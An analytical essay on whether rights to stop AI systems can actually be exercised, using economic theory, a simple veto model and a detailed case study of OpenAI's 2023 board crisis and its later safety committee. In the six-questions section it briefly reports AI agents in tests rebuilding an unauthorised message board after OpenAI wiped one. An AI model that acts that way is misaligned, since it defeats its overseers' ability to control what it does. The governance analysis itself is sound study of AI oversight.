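# Paper Authority and Usable Authority: When a Right to Stop AI Can Be Exercised

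## The difference between holding a veto and being able to use it

Formal authority, or paper authority, is the right to make a decision, such as a board's right to dismiss an AI company's chief executive or a regulator's right to order a chatbot off the market. This right comes from a law, a company charter, a contract or a published policy, and a lawyer can usually work out who has it. Usable authority is narrower, because the board or regulator has it only when its decision has a good chance of holding and it can bear the consequences.

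A veto is any right to stop something, and there are only a few ways to defeat one. Staff can leave or credibly threaten to (exodus). The target of the veto or its allies can punish the holder with financial losses, lawsuits or political trouble (retaliation). Someone can remove the holder or have another firm do the stopped work (replacement). A company can also go ahead without asking the holder (bypass).

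The matter is pressing in AI because many plans for controlling advanced systems rely on a person to order a halt. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates technical control, meaning whether anyone can monitor, constrain or halt a system, from institutional control, meaning whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide on a halt. The paper treats a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". That is a sensible default, but a power can also go unused because it works as a deterrent, and it takes some theory to distinguish such a power from one that could not be used.

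### Who holds which power

Chief executives normally report to a board of directors, which can hire and fire them, as Digital Planet's *OpenAI is a nonprofit-corporate hybrid* explains. The directors are appointed by shareholders, a nonprofit parent or a trust. Firing a chief executive changes who gives the orders but doesn't by itself stop a project. The board then needs the remaining staff to take orders from someone new.

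Inside AI companies, the power to block or delay a model's release usually belongs to the chief executive, the board or a safety committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on institutional vetoes over AI, examines nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls, and finds that in each regime the veto applies at a specific decision. Non-proliferation rules, for instance, restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry. A model release looks like that kind of decision, since it has a date and a person who signs. But Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and that the earlier ones can make it almost inevitable.

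Orders to take a product off the market come from regulators, ministries and courts. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its Claude models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

Whoever controls the machines, accounts and passwords that a system runs on decides whether to switch it off. That may be the developer, a cloud provider or the business that deployed it. Perez, a law professor, points out that a language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program turns a request such as "send this email" into an email, and the people who run that program can revoke its credentials or cut its connection whatever the model writes. AI agents, which carry out long tasks through many outside services, are harder to stop because several firms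 each control part of the system. If one firm halts its part, the activity may continue at the others.

People often have either the legal right to stop an AI system or the practical means to do so, but not both. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories code about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, what was missing depended on the type of harm. In most cases involving deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores, someone had the practical ability to intervene but no clear authority to do so. In most cases involving vehicles, robots and other systems that act physically or autonomously, the technical capacity to stop the system was missing. The 80% figure probably understates how often systems are stopped, since a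 system halted before it hurts anybody will seldom appear in a database of harms. This bias has less effect on the split between missing authority and missing capacity.

### Formal and real authority

The best-known explanation of why a right to decide may give little control comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as "the right to decide" and real authority as "the effective control over decisions". In its model, the gap between the two comes from information.

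A principal, such as a board, hires an agent, such as a management team, to find and carry out a project. Several candidate projects look identical at the start, and for each side at least one of them would turn out badly. Both sides put effort into learning which is which. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks her favourite project, whatever the agent proposed. An uninformed one can choose blindly and risk a disaster, refuse everything and get nothing, or accept the agent's proposal. Since their interests overlap at least partly, the agent's favourite is worth something to her on average, so rubber-stamping it is her best option even if she isn't lazy.

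Suppose the principal has all the formal authority but is informed only 20% of the time, while the agent is informed 90% of the time. The principal then makes the choice in 20% of cases, the agent's proposal goes through in 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to act.

Several ordinary conditions lower E. A principal with too many matters to supervise learns little about each. Urgency has a similar effect, because when a product will soon be obsolete, each week of investigation uses up some of its value, so the principal investigates briefly or not at all. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report and then have little choice but to approve it. A subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's also does better by withholding early information, because an informed superior may overrule him.

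In the basic model, the agent's proposal is never worse for the principal than no project at all, which may not be true when the veto is over a hazardous AI system. Aghion and Tirole consider in a footnote a case where one of the projects would do the principal real harm and the agent's evidence is "hard", meaning that the principal can verify it once she sees it. Even an ignorant principal then has some leverage, because she can withhold approval until the agent has ruled the harmful project out. A board that cannot itself judge a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) could likewise refuse a release until the developers produce test results that rule out specified dangers. This works only if the board, or someone it trusts, can check the results.

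Timing also affects whether a veto is used. Aghion and Tirole consider an arrangement in which the agent starts work without asking and the principal can stop it later, but only at some loss to herself. She then intervenes only when letting the work continue would harm her more than stopping it. This suggests that a product already in use is less likely to be withdrawn than an equally bad one is to be blocked before launch.

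### Exit and voice

The basic Aghion and Tirole model can leave out resignations because, under its assumptions, no decision by the superior leaves subordinates worse off than having no project. Aghion and Tirole add that a right to quit becomes a natural part of the model once a superior's choice can seriously harm subordinates. Dismissing a popular chief executive or cancelling work that staff have spent years on can do such harm.

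The economist Albert O. Hirschman supplied the usual terms for this, exit and voice, in 1970. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* defines exit as leaving an organisation one is dissatisfied with, and voice as staying and trying to change it. Hirschman developed the idea to explain why Nigeria's railways performed poorly without provoking an outcry for reform. Lowenstein (2025) explains that the angriest freight customers had switched to private truckers, so the railways lost their complaints as well as their business. Easy exit therefore weakens voice, but voice also depends on the possibility of exit, because managers can ignore complaints from people who have nowhere else to go.

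Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, treats the relationship as a bargain. Exit is costly, so leaders create a surplus when they prevent it by changing policy, and members who take part in setting policy get a share of that surplus. On this reading, a threatened exodus is a counter-veto that needs no formal authority. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the columnist Matt Levine asked "what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?" if everyone quits (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

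The strength of a threat to quit depends on the alternatives open to the staff making it. Engineers with offers from a rival can leave a laboratory without staff within a week, which stops work at that company but not elsewhere. Staff without such offers can object but do little else.

Exit also leaves fewer people inside a company who might support a veto. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that laboratories were racing toward self-improving systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads tests of the company's alignment work, stayed and said publicly that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite both as insiders who raised the alarm. Hirschman's argument suggests that although Coxon's departure sent a signal, of the two only Hubinger can still object inside the company when it makes its next decision.

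### Threats and sanctions that stay in the drawer

When a veto has any effect, the effect usually comes before anyone uses it. A committee says it will refuse a release, for example, and the developers change the plan. But carrying out the threat would often hurt the committee's own organisation, and the developers know this, which weakens the threat.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, analyses threats that the person making them would have no incentive to carry out, before or after the event. Such a threat is persuasive only if its maker can visibly rearrange his incentives so that he would want to carry it out when the time came. Schelling also observes that the more certain a threat is to be carried out, the less likely it is that anyone will have to do so. A threat is "too large" only when its size makes it hard to believe.

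He describes several ways to bind oneself. One can stake a reputation on following through, if other people can see both the promise and the outcome. One can sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. Having many similar dealings also helps. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more believably than a private motorist because it has to protect its reputation for the next accident. By the same logic, a regulator that supervises hundreds of firms has more reason to enforce an order than a board that oversees one company and expects to dismiss its chief executive at most once.

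The target of a threat has defences too, and Schelling thinks the best is to act before the other side makes its threat. For an AI company, that would mean releasing the model before the committee meets. Veto holders can also act first. Schelling gives the example of a police officer who writes a car's licence number on a numbered ticket that nobody can erase before speaking to the driver, so that any threats from the driver come too late to matter.

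Another way to bind oneself is to make the consequence automatic. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* argues, based on its three regimes, that automatic consequences work better than discretionary ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more cautious, and probably right to be. They favour rules fixed in advance, but note that such rules shift discretion to defining, measuring and verifying the trigger, which a company can still game.

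Regulators constantly face the problem of threats too drastic to use. Braithwaite (1989), in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, gives the example of an agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. The agency could hardly ever justify this politically, so its implied threat carries little weight. His remedy, which he later developed with the legal scholar Ian Ayres, is an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion and, if the firm resists, moves up through a warning letter, a civil penalty and a criminal penalty to suspending and finally revoking the licence. If the firm starts cooperating again, the regulator returns to gentler treatment. Because the regulator could plausibly take each step, firms have reason to cooperate while the sanctions are still mild, and the top sanction can deter them without being used.

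Braithwaite took some encouragement from a classification of 96 Australian agencies. One cluster, which he called "Benign Big Guns", had enormous powers and almost never used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, the Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke licences, and the oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig at ruinous cost. The classification shows only that strong powers and a mild approach tend to occur together. Braithwaite acknowledges that the data could not measure the agencies' effectiveness, and he leaves open how far a regulator can bluff. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, abandons the benign big gun idea as a general theory, citing research in which nonviolent resistance movements succeeded twice as often as armed ones. That evidence concerns violence as the final sanction, so it has rather little bearing on licences.

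A banking case is more worrying for the theory. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concern for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it never used the strongest one, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

A veto with no recorded use may be a strong deterrent or a mere formality, and we cannot tell which by counting uses. In discussing how to measure real authority, Aghion and Tirole warn that the number of overrulings understates a superior's control, because an agent who expects a refusal never makes the proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting the decisions that changed after a challenge, before any stop was needed. That seems a better measure, although it also misses the plans that nobody dared to propose.

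### A simple model

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A holder gains B if the stop holds, pays C for using the veto whatever the outcome, and loses a further L if someone reverses the decision. The chance that the stop holds is q. Using the veto pays when

qB − C − (1 − q)L > 0,

which is the same as saying that q must exceed (C + L) / (B + L).

Suppose B = 100, C = 20 and L = 40. If the stop has a 90% chance of holding, the expected value of using it is 90 − 20 − 4 = 66. At a 30% chance, the expected value is 30 − 20 − 28 = −18, and a sensible holder does nothing. The break-even chance is 60/140, or about 43%. The charter and the danger are the same in both cases, and only the expected reaction differs.

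Each way of defeating a veto changes a term in the formula. An exodus, a replacement firm or a bypass lowers q. Retaliation raises C, though with q at 0.9, C would have to rise from 20 to 86 to deter the holder. Removing the holder raises L, because a director who loses her seat also loses every later veto. Poor information lowers B. A board that sees only an even chance that the danger is real should count the benefit as 50 instead of 100. This raises the threshold from 0.43 to 0.67, so the board must be much more confident that its veto will hold than a well-informed board would need to be.

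Suppose the target also estimates q, and that it would lose 50 by giving way early and 80 from a stop that holds.

| Chance that the stop holds (q) | Holder's expected gain from using the veto | Target's expected loss if the holder uses it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −18 | 24 | The holder does nothing and the target carries on |
| 0.5 | 10 | 40 | The target carries on and the holder uses the veto |
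| 0.9 | 66 | 72 | The target gives way before any veto |

With these numbers, the target concedes once q passes 50/80, or about 0.63. The holder therefore uses the veto openly only when q is between 0.43 and 0.63, where the holder finds a fight worthwhile and the target would rather fight than concede. If the target lost only 30 instead of 50 by conceding early, this range would disappear and the holder would never use the veto openly. The vetoes that make news may well come disproportionately from contested situations, or from cases where one side has misjudged q, because the strongest and weakest vetoes are rarely used openly.

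Commitment of the kind Schelling described can make a veto threat believable without making the veto likely to succeed. Suppose the holder has publicly promised to act and would lose 25 by backing down. At q = 0.3, she now prefers to use the veto, since using it gives her −18 and backing down gives her −25. But the target still expects to lose only 24 by carrying on, compared with 50 by conceding, so it carries on and will probably win.

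The model covers only a single round, but real veto holders also care about being believed next time, which in effect raises B. It also treats q as something both sides can estimate, but in a dispute without precedent they may be guessing.

### Six questions to ask of any veto

1. Does the holder learn in time? A board that hears of a release after launch can no longer refuse it and must pay the higher price of a withdrawal. It also matters who supplies the information, since the people with most to lose from a veto are often the ones who write the briefing.

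2. Can the holder act alone? Some rights need a second body's consent, a court's approval or a unanimous vote, and Aghion and Tirole list a unanimity requirement among the things that make intervention harder. The holder may also need engineers to carry out the order.

3. Can the work continue elsewhere? The answer turns on whether staff, money and computing power can move to another company or country, and on whether a competitor already sells something similar.

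4. Who can undo the decision or remove the holder? Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a blunt test for any supervisor placed inside an AI laboratory: who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension.

5. What does use cost, and who bears it? A holder with a range of smaller sanctions can begin cheaply. One whose only power is to close the company, or to dismiss its leader, has to be ready for the full price on the first occasion.

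6. Can anyone check compliance? A company may withdraw a product in one market and leave it running in another, or rename a project and carry on. AI agents add a difficulty of their own. In 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues report, OpenAI wiped an unauthorised message board that its agents had built during tests, and within days of the tests restarting the agents had built another.

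## OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors needed nobody's permission, and no investor could remove them. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving. The directors gave way after about 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, although no court, regulator or shareholder had overruled the board.

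### The 2019 structure

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. Donations were soon too small for its plans. In 2019, to bring in $1 billion from Microsoft, the directors moved the staff and the business into a new for-profit subsidiary and kept full control of it (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*). In this "capped-profit" company, investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

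OpenAI warned every investor in writing that they might lose all their money, and advised them to view it "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI's mission, to build artificial general intelligence that is safe and benefits all of humanity, took priority over any obligation to make a profit. In 2019, OpenAI announced that its paperwork for investors and employees began with a notice of this kind in a big purple box. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

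By 2023 Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the subsidiary, but it had no seat on the board. Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that OpenAI's investors, unlike shareholders of an ordinary company, could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked.

For most of the company's history, the board did not use this power. Less than two months before the dismissal, a journalist asked director Helen Toner on stage whether she would really use the board's authority to stop OpenAI's work. She demurred, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

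Removing Altman also required a majority of the board. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *OpenAI #12* that the board once had nine members, most of them loyal to Altman, but three of his allies left and were not replaced. Of the six directors who remained in November 2023, Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman, were on one side and four were on the other: Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever later said in a deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until the board's majority was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

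### Why four directors voted to remove him

The only reason the directors gave the public was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Details came out later through journalists and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder with a rival AI company. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard testimony from the former directors and executives in May 2026.

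McCauley told the jury in a video deposition that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she said the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about what Altman told them. Aghion and Tirole's model fits her account well. The board had all the formal authority but could not trust its main source of information. Dismissing the chief executive was one of the few important decisions it could make without relying on his reports.

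Toner testified to a "pattern of behavior" by Altman (Fortune, 2026). She had already said in an interview that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of communication before ChatGPT's release.

The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey described more specific incidents, which Mowshowitz summarises. Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but Toner found that the panel had approved only one. After Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, but McCauley had not said this.

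Sutskever put the case against Altman in a 52-page memo, which he sent only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. He kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear", according to Marketing AI Institute's report on his deposition. Much of the case came through Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who supplied most of the memo's screenshots. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her accounts with several of the people they concerned, because it "didn't occur" to him.

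After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They thought the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. They also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

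OpenAI released only this summary, and the directors who commissioned the review were already governing alongside Altman. Still, its finding on motive agrees with statements from the time. It can also be reconciled with the testimony, because a director who catches the chief executive misreporting a safety approval can lose confidence in him without believing that any product is dangerous. Toner and McCauley repeated their complaint after the review, saying that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", in a statement reprinted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

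### The five days

On the night of Thursday 16 November, the board told Murati, who was to become interim chief executive, about the dismissal. At noon the next day, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman and learned that he had been removed as chief executive and as a director. Brockman lost his board seat and soon quit the company in protest.

Confino reports that Microsoft received one minute's notice, while Fried and Reiter cite a report of "just a few minutes". Either way, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could do nothing about the dismissal. He told the jury that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least" and that a director should have called him beforehand, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. That Friday, Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI, Murati and her team.

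Microsoft was soon privately pressing for Altman's return, as were OpenAI's senior managers and other investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (Mowshowitz, 2023) records that Altman's supporters gave the directors until 5 p.m. on Saturday to resign, and then until 5 p.m. on Sunday. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup."

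The board published nothing further. In a memo to staff, the company said the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance" or to its financial, safety or security practices, and blamed a "breakdown in communications", as Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* and others reported. Staff still knew almost nothing about what Altman had done.

During the negotiations Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty "to allow the company to die". One of them, whom Sutskever identified as Toner, answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. The answer was a defensible reading of the 2019 documents, which ranked the mission above investors' money. But it was a disastrous way to calm 770 people whose jobs were at stake, and the staff soon used it against the board.

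Sutskever said in his deposition that over the weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose executives would have taken over the leadership, and that his colleagues supported the idea much more than he did. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. Toner has disputed his account, saying that she did not arrange the call and that the other directors did not support a merger.

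On Sunday 19 November Altman came to the office wearing a visitor's pass, at the invitation of Murati and other executives. The press reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign, but that the two sides could not agree on who would replace them or whether the board would clear Altman of wrongdoing. By the evening Murati was trying to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission".

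A few hours later, at 2:53 a.m. New York time on Monday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft, "together with colleagues". At 8:15 Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

The employees' letter appeared the same day. The signatories accused the directors of incompetence and bad faith, and of having "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. They wrote that they might resign and join Microsoft, and would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned, two new lead independent directors joined the board, and Altman and Brockman returned. The first count was 505 names, which rose to about 650 and then to about 700, or roughly 91% of the staff. Murati's name was listed first and Sutskever's twelfth.

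The two sides settled on the night of Tuesday 21 November, and the agreement was public by Wednesday. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. The staff did not get everything they had asked for, since D'Angelo kept his seat and Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after the WilmerHale review.

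### What made the threat to leave credible

In most companies a letter like this would be hard to believe, because hundreds of people would have to find new jobs at the same time and many would quietly stay. Microsoft made the letter believable by offering jobs to all of them. Nadella's announcement came first, and the employees referred to it in their letter, writing that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". Nadella confirmed the offer to Bloomberg on the Monday. He testified that Microsoft "wanted to hang on to the band". He said he had worried about a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google, Musk or a new company of their own.

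OpenAI's models also ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Nadella promised Altman's new group the resources it would need. Confino considered Microsoft's ability to withhold computing power from OpenAI an even stronger form of leverage than the money. There is no good evidence that Microsoft used it. Mowshowitz wrote at the time that nobody outside knew what leverage the company had used, and reports of Nadella's testimony don't settle the matter. Even without a threat, however, staff and directors could both work out what might happen.

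The evidence on Microsoft's rights to the technology is less exact. Nadella told the jury that even if OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would still have had a stake in the AI under development. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter". But the subsidiary's operating agreement was private, and neither remark shows how much of OpenAI's work a new team could legally have continued.

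This combination also undermined the directors' last argument. Destroying OpenAI might have served its mission if the work had stopped, but the same people would have continued it at Microsoft without a nonprofit board over them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft if Altman didn't return, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. She was probably not the only employee who reasoned this way.

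Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was weeks away from closing a share sale that valued it at $86 billion, with more buyers than shares, according to Mowshowitz. Commentators often cite the sale as a reason for the revolt, and it very probably was one. But a mass move to Microsoft would have wrecked the value of the shares employees hoped to sell, so the sale gave them a strong reason to want Altman back and a weaker reason to carry out their threat to leave if he didn't return. Microsoft's offer partly offset this by making leaving bearable. It is unknown how many people signed for the money. Sutskever, who owned shares, said in his deposition that he had not been concerned about losing them.

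The board never learned whether 700 people would have left. The threat was still believable because the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and the interim chief executive the board had appointed three days earlier.

### Structure or preparation

One explanation of the board's defeat is that no board with OpenAI's structure could have withstood the company's staff and investors. OpenAI needed billions of dollars of computing power from a single partner, and it paid employees partly in shares. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, wrote after the crisis that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". Fried and Reiter cite several other scholars who expect directors of this kind to yield to investors, founders and staff. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) quotes Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University, who thought the nonprofit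 structure was sensible for OpenAI's strategy but said that "perhaps the pressure to monetize this technology is just too great".

The actions of Murati and Sutskever support this view most strongly. Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and at the trial she accused him of "creating chaos" and of telling different people opposite things. Yet according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever had written the memo and argued for dismissal, and he testified that he signed the letter to save the company. Both knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone and still signed the letter. A fuller public explanation might therefore have persuaded fewer people than the board's critics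 suppose.

Other observers think the board could have won if it had prepared, and a good deal of evidence supports that view too. The directors informed Murati only the night before. According to a passage from Hagey's book, reproduced in *More details of when Sam Altman was fired by the OpenAI board* (2025), they had "banked on Murati calming employees" while they looked for a permanent successor. But they had not secured her agreement to the dismissal, and she spent the weekend pressing them to justify it. Nadella couldn't get clear answers from them either, and called the affair "amateur city". WilmerHale's lawyers concluded that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry or hearing Altman's side. They added that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company.

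Sutskever's deposition supports this. He said he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way", and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Of the six questions, the directors had checked that they could act alone but had hardly asked whether the work could continue elsewhere. The governance experts MacLellan interviewed named further mistakes, such as leaving out the board's chair and announcing the news on a Friday afternoon, when staff had no time to discuss it with anyone.

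Some of this criticism underrates the directors' problem. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have made the discussions "disappear", each person they consulted increased the risk that he would hear of the plan and stop it. Asking Microsoft for its support would have meant telling the investor with the most to lose. The board chose surprise over allies, which was understandable when it had only four votes out of six.

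But the case for secrecy ended when the board made its announcement on Friday. The directors could then have given staff examples, but they gave none. According to Hagey, they felt unable to reveal that Murati was their main source. Mowshowitz objects that this doesn't explain why they didn't give Murati herself their reasons. A legal worry may have played some part, since a statement clearing Altman during the negotiations could have exposed the directors legally after what they had already said about him. They could still have described the false report about safety approvals, for example.

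The preparation explanation accounts better for the sequence of events. Microsoft's first public statement supported the new leadership, and the letter came on the fourth day, after the board had lost one interim chief executive and chosen another whom the staff had not asked for. Employees were also watching each other, and anyone who expected most colleagues to leave had little reason to stay, so the number prepared to go could grow quickly once some were. A successor who had committed to the job in advance and could defend the decision to staff on Friday afternoon might have slowed this. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that OpenAI "could easily have moved forward with a different CEO" if Altman had not threatened to destroy the company.

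"Easily" seems too strong. Even a well-prepared board would have faced the same share sale, dependence on Microsoft, and popular founder with many offers. Preparation would have raised the chance that the decision held, perhaps by a lot, but investors would still have had an interest in reversing it. The opposite claim, that the structure could never have worked, rests on a single attempt, which the directors handled badly.

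### Did the directors set back their own aim?

Fried and Reiter argue that the directors caused "double trouble" by nearly wiping out the investors and achieving the opposite of what the directors wanted. Altman kept his job, all but one of the directors who had opposed him left the board, and Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded people at OpenAI, eventually left to found competing companies. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in an earlier dispute at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They suspect that directors who answered to people with money at risk would never have let either crisis happen.

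The first half of the charge, about harm to investors, is weak on its own. Investors had read warnings in purple boxes that they might lose everything, and Fried and Reiter accept that harming investors would not prove failure if it had advanced the mission. Investors also came close to a loss, but the collapse they feared did not happen. At the 2026 trial, one of Microsoft's lawyers told the jury that the nonprofit's own stake in the business was worth about $200 billion.

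Whether the directors defeated their own purpose depends on what the purpose was. Fried and Reiter, relying mainly on press reports from the time, think that worries about safety were at least part of the motive. WilmerHale's finding contradicts this. So does Shear, who wrote when he took the job that he had checked and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Fried and Reiter anticipate this objection and argue that the motive makes no difference, because the damage followed in any case. They are partly right, since reinstating Altman in a stronger position was also a defeat if the directors wanted a chief executive who kept the board informed.

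The departures are harder to attribute to the crisis. Fried and Reiter say that it "may well have caused, or at least accelerated" them. Sutskever stayed until May 2024 and said in his deposition that he left because he had a big new vision that suited a new company. Campbell's account supports their view more. She testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. She also testified that at the end of 2024 OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. She left soon afterwards.

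A fair test would also compare the outcome with what would have happened if the board had done nothing. If Hagey's reporting is right, Altman was already trying to get Toner off the board, and if he had succeeded, the board would have become less independent without a public fight. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that it should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from one. On that view, the directors had a duty to act, and their mistake was how they did it.

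Mowshowitz, writing a year before Fried and Reiter, describes much the same aftermath and blames Altman for it. He says OpenAI lost most of its strongest alignment researchers because Altman was willing to destroy the company and the board was not. The nonprofit still formally controls the business, even after a restructuring in 2025. Altman used to tell interviewers that the board's power to fire him was important, but Mowshowitz thinks that power now means very little in practice.

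## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to halt a release

Since October 2025, a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board has had the right to stop the company from releasing a model, under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. This power is narrower than the one the directors used against Altman in 2023, and it should be easier to use, because delaying a product doesn't require 770 employees to accept a new chief executive. In May 2026 the committee's chair testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that nobody had pushed back.

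### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI had tried a release veto before, through a Deployment Safety Board it ran jointly with Microsoft. The board was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them to users. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for that approval. This was the simplest form of bypass, since Microsoft could ignore the board without disputing its authority.

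Murati testified in 2026 that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told her a model did not need a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported a similar allegation by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, who said that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023 without a review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, was asked to assume that this was true. He answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe.

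His answer makes sense if a review is meant to find out whether a model is safe. But a chief executive who also decides which models need a review can avoid an unwelcome finding without arguing about safety. As far as is publicly known, nobody outside the two companies could force them to submit a model to the joint board.

### From recommendations to approval

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. Roth, in *OpenAI has a new safety team*, reported that Altman led it with the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and that it would make recommendations on "critical safety and security decisions". As an advisory committee led by the chief executive, it had no veto over him.

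Altman stepped down from the committee later that year. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its new chair. On 15 September 2024 the nonprofit's directors signed a document setting out the committee's authority. OpenAI has not published it, although one sentence of it appears in the later agreement with California.

The committee's powers became enforceable by outsiders because OpenAI wanted to restructure. In December 2024 it proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The new company would have run the business, while the nonprofit would have held a minority of the shares and funded charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

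State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed two of them not to object to its recapitalization. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, spent more than a year on her review and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, and OpenAI agreed in 2025.

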